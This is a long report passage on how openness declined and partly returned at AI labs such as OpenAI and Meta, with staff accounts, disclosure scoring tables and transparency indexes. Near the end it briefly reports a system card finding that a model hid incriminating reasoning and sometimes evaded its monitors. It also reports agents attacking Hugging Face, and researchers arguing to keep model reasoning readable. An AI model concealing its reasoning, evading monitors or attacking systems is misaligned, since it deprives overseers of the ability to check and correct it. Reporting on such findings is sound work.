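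On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI group, without publishing the weights. The model was available through the Meta AI app and website, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) promised selected partners a private preview of an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this limited access made Muse Spark more proprietary than competitors' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

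Meta's hope of releasing later versions openly makes safety an unlikely reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Later versions would normally be more capable, so if Meta had thought the first one too dangerous to release, it would have had even more reason to withhold its successors. The Next Web (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that a company gives up a competitive advantage if it publishes its designs while rivals are trying to catch up. This would also explain why Meta expected to be more open later, because an early model can become less commercially valuable once the company has built a better one.

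Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model was distilled from the larger Muse model, meaning it was trained to imitate it. SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) that the model was also compressed enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use and change the model commercially. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), Willison considered this an improvement on Llama's "janky" licences.

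Muse Glimmer had a more open licence than Llama, but it was not Meta's best model. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, also promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. On September 2 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang called "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). An open version of 1.2 would then be one release behind Meta's newest model.

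Constellation Research attributed the return to open weights to demand from businesses, which wanted more control over their models as the cost of running AI rose. Zuckerberg made a political argument in a letter that accompanied Muse Glimmer. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source" in it. Both reasons may be genuine, since a small open model can attract developers to Meta and spread AI more widely without giving competitors the company's strongest system.

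### How one lab's secrecy could spread to others

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all kept important research private in the first months of 2023. They may have influenced one another, because each lab that withholds research could make it easier for the next to do the same. A lab that publishes while its rivals do not gives away ideas and gets fewer in return. It also gains less in recruitment, because researchers who want to publish have fewer open labs to choose from.

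The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In one of his examples, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. Someone with a threshold of zero will riot even if no one else has.

This example applies the model to five imaginary labs with invented thresholds. Each lab withholds its methods once the number of other labs withholding theirs reaches its threshold. In the first case, labs A, B, C, D and E have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the second case, B's threshold is 2 and the others are unchanged.

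| Round | Labs withholding if B's threshold is 1 | Labs withholding if B's threshold is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, B, C | A |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | A |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | A |

When B's threshold is 1, B withholds once A does. C withholds once both of them have, and so on until all five labs are closed. When B's threshold is 2, B waits for another lab besides A. C is also waiting for two labs, so only A withholds. The average threshold rises only from 2 to 2.2, but the number of closed labs falls from five to one.

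If real labs behaved like this, an industry could become closed even though most labs had not wanted secrecy. Four of the five labs in the illustration would have stayed open if the others had. A modest incentive for one lab to keep publishing could then have a large effect, if it reached the right lab at the right time. But nobody has measured the thresholds of real AI companies, and the model assumes that each company responds only to how many rivals have stopped publishing, not to which ones they are or what they withhold.

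The events of 2023 fit the model only partly. Anthropic's stated reason did not depend on what others published, so its threshold for withholding capabilities research was probably close to zero. Its policy also predated the GPT-4 report, so it could not have been a response to it. Google reportedly acted because a rival had used Google's papers to help build a successful product, not because it was copying a rival's secrecy. ChatGPT had shown every large lab at once that language models could be valuable products. The labs might all have become more secretive for that reason, even if none had paid attention to the others' publication policies.

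The case for imitation is stronger with PaLM 2, because Google withheld details about it two months after OpenAI withheld the size and training details of GPT-4. But Google already had its own rule and commercial reasons for withholding details. Internal evidence, such as a discussion of whether Google could now omit the number of weights because OpenAI had, would help show whether Google was imitating OpenAI or both companies were responding to competition in the same way.

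### Labs that still release weights

DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi still release weights, so the illustration, in which every lab eventually closes, does not describe the whole industry. The model could account for them if they had very high thresholds, but anyone could explain any open lab that way after the fact. The three companies may also pay more attention to other open developers than to OpenAI or Google, in which case secrecy at the largest American labs would have little effect on their decisions.

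Secrecy at some labs may also make openness more attractive to others. When the leading models are available only through an API, a competitor can win over developers who want to run and modify a model themselves. Fortune's account of Llama supports this, since Meta used open weights to distinguish itself from closed rivals. After DeepMind tightened its rules, Abildgaard similarly told European researchers that they could stand out from the American giants by collaborating. The simple threshold model leaves out this incentive because it assumes that another closed lab can only push the rest towards closing.

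The theoretical model also does not fit Meta's decisions in 2026 well. In it, a lab that has closed its models has no reason to reopen them unless other labs do so first. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April but released those of Muse Glimmer in August, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still keeping their best models closed. Meta's own position and the difference between Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer explain these decisions better than the number of rivals that kept their models closed.

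The threshold model may work better for information other than weights. A lab that publishes its weights can attract developers even if it says little about its training data, and disclosing the data could help competitors or expose the lab to lawsuits. Labs that disagree about releasing weights could therefore still follow one another in withholding their data.

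## What staff knew and how they understood each step

Hundreds of employees, and later thousands, worked under each new restriction, though the threshold model treats each lab as a single decision-maker. Employees could resist a gradual change only if they noticed it. OpenAI's employees have left the fullest record, but much of it comes from leaders or people who quit.

### Whose accounts survive

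The journalist Karen Hao published an early investigation of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, after three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, she concluded that competitiveness and the need for money had eroded the company's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Many current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they had no permission to speak or feared retaliation. Their accounts suggested a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy", according to an extract in Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020).

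Hao's article came out four months before OpenAI launched the API and three years before GPT-4. If she represented her sources fairly, some insiders were comparing OpenAI with its founding ideals before it took these larger steps. That is evidence against the idea that people judged each step only against the last one. But the conclusion was Hao's own summary, which doesn't show how many of the people she interviewed agreed with it. Employees with a grievance also had more reason to risk talking to her.

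For her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives. She also obtained an email that Altman sent to staff after the 2020 article. He accepted that it was fair to criticise OpenAI for an image that did not match the reality, but said it was good that the organisation had adapted, including by becoming more confidential. Staff who read the email therefore knew that secrecy had increased and that the chief executive approved.

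The court exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, including the founders' 2016 emails, mostly record what leaders thought. So do the documents behind an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. According to Tech Brew, the magazine used memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, a former head of safety, took while he worked at OpenAI. Notes written at the time are better evidence than memories, but Tech Brew says these concern broken safety commitments, which is a different issue from publishing less.

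This record mostly leaves out employees who stayed and said nothing in public, some of whom may have objected in private. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Coxon was warning about the pace of development, not secrecy, but the message shows that an opinion can be common inside a lab well before outsiders hear it.

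### The Charter and GPT-2

Some of OpenAI's policy and safety staff had argued for less openness before OpenAI predicted it in the Charter. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, had 26 authors, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. The lead author, Miles Brundage, was then at Oxford and joined OpenAI later that year. The paper recommended exploring ways to assess the risks of research before publishing it, and ways to give people access to a system through a central provider. OpenAI adopted a version of the second idea when it launched the API two years later.

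These three men therefore agreed on safety grounds, at least to the general principle. Brockman's view of the Charter's forecast at the time is harder to establish, and the main accounts of OpenAI do not record how ordinary employees took it. They probably knew the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), which summarises Hao's investigation, describes the Charter as having acquired a "quasi-religious quality". But employees may have interpreted it differently from one another. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalled a running joke that every employee would give a different answer about what the company was trying to do. Staff with no shared idea of the goal would also have found it hard to agree on whether a restriction departed from it.

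Clark gave the clearest explanation from inside OpenAI during the staged release of GPT-2. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research. The field had none, he said, so OpenAI was creating its own. Brundage defended the staged release in OpenAI's follow-up report, which he co-wrote. Both treated withholding the weights as an unusual step that needed explaining.

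In 2019 Clark defended the exercise mainly as practice. By 2024 he was at Anthropic, and in the essay that Willison quoted he emphasized how hard it is to time a forecast correctly. The later essay is therefore a poor guide to what he thought he was doing in 2019.

In the main accounts from 2019, no named OpenAI employee objects to the staged release. People outside the company noticed that it could change what others regarded as normal. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

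### The API and GPT-4

In the June 2020 announcement of the API, Brockman and his colleagues Mira Murati and Peter Welinder gave revenue as their first reason for selling access instead of open-sourcing the models, and they also cited misuse.

Amodei had led much of the work on GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, and people often assumed that they had objected to OpenAI's commercial turn. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that this was untrue and that he had been involved in commercialising GPT-3 himself. By then he ran a company that sold its models the same way, so he had a reason not to condemn the practice. Still, his account is specific, and it indicates that he accepted the sale of access. The usual accounts of the launch don't cover what he, Clark and Brundage thought in June 2020 about withholding GPT-3's weights.

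Hao and Charlie Warzel described the wider divisions among staff in The Atlantic in November 2023. As Hao discussed with Tech Policy Press, their reporting drew on ten current and former employees. One group wanted rapid commercialisation, while another feared that AI might threaten human survival. Altman had referred to such groups as "tribes" in a 2019 email. Both groups had reasons to accept an API, which brought in money and let OpenAI stop misuse. Employees who valued open publication for its own sake had no obvious allies in either group, which may help explain why the restriction caused so little recorded conflict inside the company.

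When OpenAI launched GPT-4, Sutskever told journalists that the company was keeping its methods secret mainly because of competition, and that safety was a less pressing reason. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that around the middle of 2023 he was also telling employees they would need protection once they had created AGI. A researcher who believed him could have supported secrecy on safety grounds, even though OpenAI's main public reason was commercial.

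Fortune reported that two days after the launch, Emad Mostaque, then head of the rival company Stability AI, made a public offer to any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open AI. Employees who objected to the policy therefore had somewhere else to go, but some might have stayed for the pay, the colleagues or the research. Coverage of the launch quotes no named current employee opposing the policy.

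The known objections came later and mostly concerned limits on publishing research about the risks of AGI. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish such research. He said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

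Brundage left two months later, after more than six years. He wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). In his farewell post, he said that it was reasonable for companies to restrict some publications and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but that the constraints had become too much for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research elsewhere.

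Brundage is an unusually good witness because he supported restrictions, helped draft them and then watched them tighten over several years. His post is evidence that people deliberately wrote OpenAI's publishing rules, and did so more than once. OpenAI has kept those rules private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone compared a new version with how OpenAI published in 2015 or only with the previous version.

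Kokotajlo and Brundage complained about limits on research into risks and policy. In these reports, neither demanded that OpenAI disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model. The same October article in Fortune reported a complaint more closely related to the withheld details. Suchir Balaji, a former researcher, alleged that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. He too spoke publicly only after leaving.

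Staff may have stopped objecting to secrecy about methods because they had become used to it. Or they may have decided, as Anthropic had, that a lab should keep capabilities research private and publish safety research. These former employees' statements fit either explanation.

### Restricted projects and fast hiring

Employees need some knowledge of what a policy covers to judge it properly. Compartmentalization reduces that knowledge by limiting information about a project to the people assigned to it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

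Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described the company's secrecy in a blog post, which Thubron summarised in *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. He found OpenAI "a very secretive place" and could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What It’s Like to Work at OpenAI*. He also said that Slack, the company's messaging system, had separate workspaces with different permissions.

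This evidence mostly shows that staff could have judged poorly, not that they did. Any outsider could see that OpenAI had stopped publishing the size of its models, so staff didn't need access to a restricted project to notice. But compartmentalization would have made the reason harder to check. An employee who heard that a method was too dangerous to publish could not assess the claim without knowing the method.

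French-Owen wrote about OpenAI's secrecy within weeks of leaving. But he also praised the company for distributing the benefits of AI, because anyone could use ChatGPT and outside developers soon got most new models through the API. He measured openness by access, the meaning OpenAI had gradually adopted in its official documents. Someone who holds that view can consider a company both very secretive and true to its mission.

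*Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes French-Owen as saying that the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during his stay of just over a year, which put him in the top 30 percent by length of service. About seven in ten of his colleagues had therefore joined after May 2024. By then, secrecy about the main models was already normal at OpenAI, which had withheld the details of GPT-4 more than a year earlier.

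New employees could easily have taken the secrecy as their baseline, as the fisheries experts did with depleted stocks, but the figures show only when people joined. New employees could read the GPT-3 paper for comparison, and those who came straight from universities may have been more surprised by the secrecy than colleagues who had watched it grow. A survey asking long-serving and new staff to judge the same restriction would help settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

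Employees who see a problem still have to act together. When the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced her resignation in May 2024, she suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its teams, according to Fortune (2024). This is one former employee's interpretation, but if she was right, such divisions would help explain why people who had noticed a change did little about it.

### Equity and exit agreements

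OpenAI paid employees partly in profit participation units, which give holders a contractual claim on the company's future profits but no ownership. Staff who held them therefore shared the company's commercial interest in keeping the weights and methods private.

Such an interest can bias judgement, but its existence does not prove that it did. Researchers who wanted secrecy for safety reasons would have behaved the same way. High pay could also make employees bolder, because it reflected how hard they were to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for elite researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave those researchers enormous leverage over their employers.

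The exit agreements more directly affected what the public could learn. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019. Kokotajlo had declined to sign, although he expected to lose his equity, and told Piper about the terms.

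Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit documents and released most former employees from it.

OpenAI employees saw the exit agreements as they were leaving, after they had formed a view of the company, so these are poor evidence that anyone's judgement was blunted. The agreements do make it harder to treat former employees' silence as a sign that they had no objections. Those who left between 2019 and May 2024 had lived through the release of GPT-2, the API or the launch of GPT-4, and some may have wanted to object but felt unable to. Kokotajlo, Brundage and Balaji all made their complaints about publishing or training data in the months after OpenAI changed its exit terms. This timing suggests the old terms may have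 discouraged such complaints, though the press had also become much more interested in OpenAI by then.

### The protests of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI faced a wave of public criticism in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling future superhuman systems with Sutskever, wrote as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman and Brockman replied in a joint note, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), that it was hard to make a technology safe when nobody had done it before. They were arguing about how much the company cared about safety, and publication was at most a minor issue.

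The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation* (Knight, 2024) covered its call for whistleblower protections. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted employees to be free to go public if no adequate channel existed. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

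The signatories clearly knew that outsiders had too little information about the labs, and some were willing to risk their careers over it. Yet they accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. They asked for less than a researcher who still held the publishing norm of 2015 would have. They wanted a right to disclose dangers, and did not ask the labs to release withheld architectures, training methods or weights.

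Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what it could publish. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relied on WIRED's reporting. At least one other member of the team had left. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* relays WIRED's finding that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about work showing that AI could harm the economy.

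Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a message to staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI was no longer only a research institution, and that because it also released AI, people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. That gives a company a reason to work on solutions, but it doesn't explain why the company should delay or soften a finding about the problem.

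Cunningham's departure is good evidence that an employee could notice a restriction even when it left no visible gap in a technical report. His complaint resembles those of DeepMind researchers who objected to their employer's embargo. In both cases the restriction applied to work the employees themselves wanted to publish, and researchers are more likely to notice that than a missing figure in someone else's paper.

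### What staff could change in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI's researchers had shown that they could influence its leaders. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates favourable to the AI industry. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed the company's head of global affairs to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). According to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), Kwon showed staff a preview of a blog post on June 1. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group the same day. Brockman later scrapped plans to donate another $25 million.

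Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but attributed the company's positions to how fast its technology was advancing. Curi reports that executives had been adapting to public hostility towards AI, so they might have made some of these changes without pressure from staff.

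The last condition for creeping norm change is that nobody with the power to reverse course compares the final norm with the original one. If researchers can make OpenAI's president abandon a donation, they have some of that power. But the victories Curi describes concern political spending and regulation. The Illinois bill might lead to more disclosure, but she reports no campaign to make OpenAI publish model sizes or training methods again. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had meanwhile backed a petition for slower development, and researchers who fear that AI is advancing too fast have little reason to demand that their employers publish the methods behind it.

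### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni all worked on safety. OpenAI had suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* calls those designs one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. In 2020, OpenAI had published the number of layers in GPT-3 and their width.

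The dispute arose from the written reasoning that OpenAI had introduced with o1, which safety researchers wanted to keep monitoring. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

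By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.

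OpenAI and the researchers disagree about nearly everything that followed. OpenAI's research leaders wrote in an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the three had described. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal, whose report Mint carried, that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

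The three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

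Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni and his colleagues understood, despite compartmentalization, what a secret design might mean for safety, and they took their objection to the company's leaders before it became public. But Korbak says former colleagues have since told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and OpenAI says it encourages such debate. Even so, employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid conversations that the rules allow.

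Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that he had shown three outside researchers a document about safety and security after removing anything sensitive. In both his account and Balesni's, the employee thought he had taken out the secrets, and the company either disagreed about what counted as mishandling them or had other evidence that it did not publish.

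The fired researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to let independent experts check its safety work. They did not ask it to publish its designs. Outside checks still raised the question of secrecy. When the nonprofit METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

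## How much disclosure fell in total, and which steps were reversed

Architecture is only one of the eight disclosure items. Counting all eight for four of OpenAI's models shows roughly how much the company stopped publishing and when.

### The count from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

This section uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, to represent the current generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced an improved version that November. In the table, "full" means that OpenAI published the item or its main figures, "partial" means it published a portion or a general description, and "none" means it published nothing specific. "Full" earns one point and "partial" earns half a point.

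| Item | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Test results | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Architecture and size | Full | Full | None | None |
| Training compute | None | Full | None | Partial |
| Data | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Training method | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Code | Partial | None | None | None |
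| Weights | Full | None | None | None |
| Points out of 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

Some of these marks are debatable. GPT-2 gets full marks for its weights because OpenAI eventually released them all, and none for compute because its paper gave no figure. OpenAI called GPT-4 "Transformer-style", but that description gets no marks because it was true of nearly every large language model in 2023. Every model gets full marks for test results, even where outsiders could not repeat the tests.

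OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training in two short paragraphs. It says that OpenAI filtered "diverse datasets" and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, as with its other reasoning models. Astra's half point for compute comes from a statement about hardware. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 specialised processors at its Texas data centre. Nobody can calculate the compute from that without knowing how long the processors ran.

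OpenAI's disclosure total did not change between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI lost 1.5 points for withholding GPT-3's weights and code, but gained 1.5 for publishing the training compute and fuller settings. The total fell 2.5 points with GPT-4, because OpenAI disclosed less about the architecture, compute and method, and rose half a point with Astra. It fell 2 points from GPT-2 to Astra.

In this count, one large drop accounts for much of the total loss of disclosure. The drop was less sudden than it looks, because OpenAI had already left out the size and the breakdown of the training data when it launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5.

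The result also depends on how many points each item gets. Model weights should arguably count for more than a compute figure. If they count for three points instead of one, the totals become 7.5, 5.5, 3 and 3.5. OpenAI's score then falls by 2 points with GPT-3 and 2.5 with GPT-4, and the overall fall of 4 points is much larger than either step.

OpenAI disclosed more about compute and method with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, and later withdrew most of that. Comparing only the first and last models misses this reversal. If each item is scored by the most OpenAI ever disclosed on it, the total is 7 points, twice Astra's score. An employee who compared Astra with GPT-4 would see a slight improvement, and would have to remember the best practice on each item to see that half of it had gone.

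The table doesn't cover a model's limitations or the rules for using it, where OpenAI became more informative. In *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI’s GPT Models*, Xu and Mustafaraj (2024) examined OpenAI's model reports and usage policies from the first GPT in 2018 to GPT-4. They rated how comprehensive and accessible the information was on a three-level scale for each of nine dimensions. They found that information about limitations and downstream uses became clearer, while the development process became more opaque. They also found little evidence about the models' real-world effects and too little detail about safety measures.

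Their study ends with GPT-4, but Astra's system card fits the same pattern. In it, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. This disclosure is useful and unflattering, but readers have almost no information for judging whether the model's design caused the problem.

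### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index extends the comparison to other companies. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the researchers let the companies respond to their scores.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 |
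| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

The new procedure accounted for much of the rise in 2024. Companies could earn points by putting unpublished information into their reports, and on average they did so for 16.6 of the 100 questions. Some of these disclosures were substantial, since several companies revealed their training compute for the first time. The disclosures also suggest that companies had withheld some facts only because nobody had asked for them in a way that affected a public ranking.

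The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because Wan and colleagues changed the questions as well as the companies. The questions about acquiring data, for example, now ask for the five largest sources of each kind, such as licensed, synthetic or user data. Companies are especially secretive about data, so harder questions about it could lower their scores even if they disclosed as much as before. Newly added companies also contributed to the fall, including xAI, which scored only 14.

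The researchers scored six companies in all three years: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Those five losses average about 11 points, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole, so some of the overall fall comes from other companies. Measuring how much of the rest comes from the new questions would require scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 questions.

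The rankings are better evidence of a real change. In 2023 Meta and OpenAI came first and second among the six, and in 2025 they came last and second to last. A harder test would lower every company's score, but it would not by itself move the top two companies to the bottom unless the new questions favored their rivals. The missing reports don't explain the drop either, because Meta and OpenAI both submitted reports in 2025 and Anthropic did not. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 66 over the three editions, so a company could become more open in the same market.

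Anthropic had promised less openness than OpenAI, yet by 2025 it disclosed more. It met all but two of the requirements that OpenAI met, and some that OpenAI did not. The two it missed concerned rewards for reporting flaws in its AI and its policy on retaining and deleting data. Wan and colleagues also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95.

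### Why academic research became more open

Researchers at the main AI conferences became more open during the period when OpenAI was withholding more. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked a sample of 160 by hand. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both public code and public data rose from 11 to 64 percent, while the share with neither fell from 29 to 4 percent.

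The figure for data includes any paper whose experiments relied on at least one public dataset, even if its researchers released nothing new. Better evidence of a change in behaviour is the share of the papers that made code available, which rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024.

Coakley and colleagues estimated that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent. They based this on success rates from an earlier study and did not rerun any experiments themselves. That study had reproduced six of seven papers with public code and data (86 percent) and five of fifteen with public data alone (33 percent). In 2024, 64 percent of papers had both and another 27 percent had only data, which gives 0.64 × 86 + 0.27 × 33, or about 64 percent. The estimate is rough because the earlier rates came from just 22 papers.

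Conferences encouraged the change with checklists that asked researchers what they had documented, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. The share of papers with public code had been rising by about 4 percentage points a year, and afterwards it rose by nearly 6. The share that specified their hardware grew by half a point a year before 2019 and by more than 7 points a year afterwards. OpenAI refused to disclose GPT-4's hardware in the middle of the later period.

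These trends are compatible because academics had less to lose by publishing than leading labs did. An academic who publishes code gains recognition and citations, and usually has no product that a rival could copy. The code may also be of little use to a competitor if it runs a modest experiment on a public dataset. A lab that publishes the method behind its best model helps rivals copy a product that it spent heavily to develop and sells by the query.

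The conference study also missed most of what the labs withheld, because it covered only papers that appeared at the five conferences. A paper that DeepMind blocked would not lower the percentages. Even if every frontier lab had stopped publishing, the percentages would have changed little, because these conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

Academic standards for disclosure became stricter while OpenAI and Google relaxed their own, so the labs were not just following a decline in openness across AI research. Researchers who moved from a university to a lab in 2024 had probably shared more of their work than those who made the same move in 2015.

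### gpt-oss and the return of open weights

OpenAI later reversed part of its policy on weights. In early 2025, Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He said this within two weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests.

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The two versions have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights and were released under the Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI also published the architecture, code for running the models and the number of processor-hours that training took. Users could read the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden with o1. OpenAI withheld the training data and code. Scored the same way as the other models, gpt-oss would get about 6.5 points, more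 than GPT-2.

OpenAI could not stop people from retraining gpt-oss to remove its safeguards, so before the release it trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these versions did not reach the level its safety rules classed as high risk. This tested the danger more directly than monitoring GPT-2 had, because it did not depend on malicious users revealing themselves.

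Competition is the most likely reason for the timing. Developers who wanted to run a model on their own computers were choosing Chinese models, and OpenAI earned nothing from those developers by staying closed. OpenAI gave up little with the release, since its best models remained private. Two days later it launched GPT-5 without publishing the weights or the size. Meta made a similar choice in 2026 when it opened Muse Glimmer and kept its strongest model closed.

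Releasing weights does not make a company open about other things. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-model developers, averaged 30 points in the 2025 Index, below the overall average. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also released open models, averaged 81.

### What the law requires

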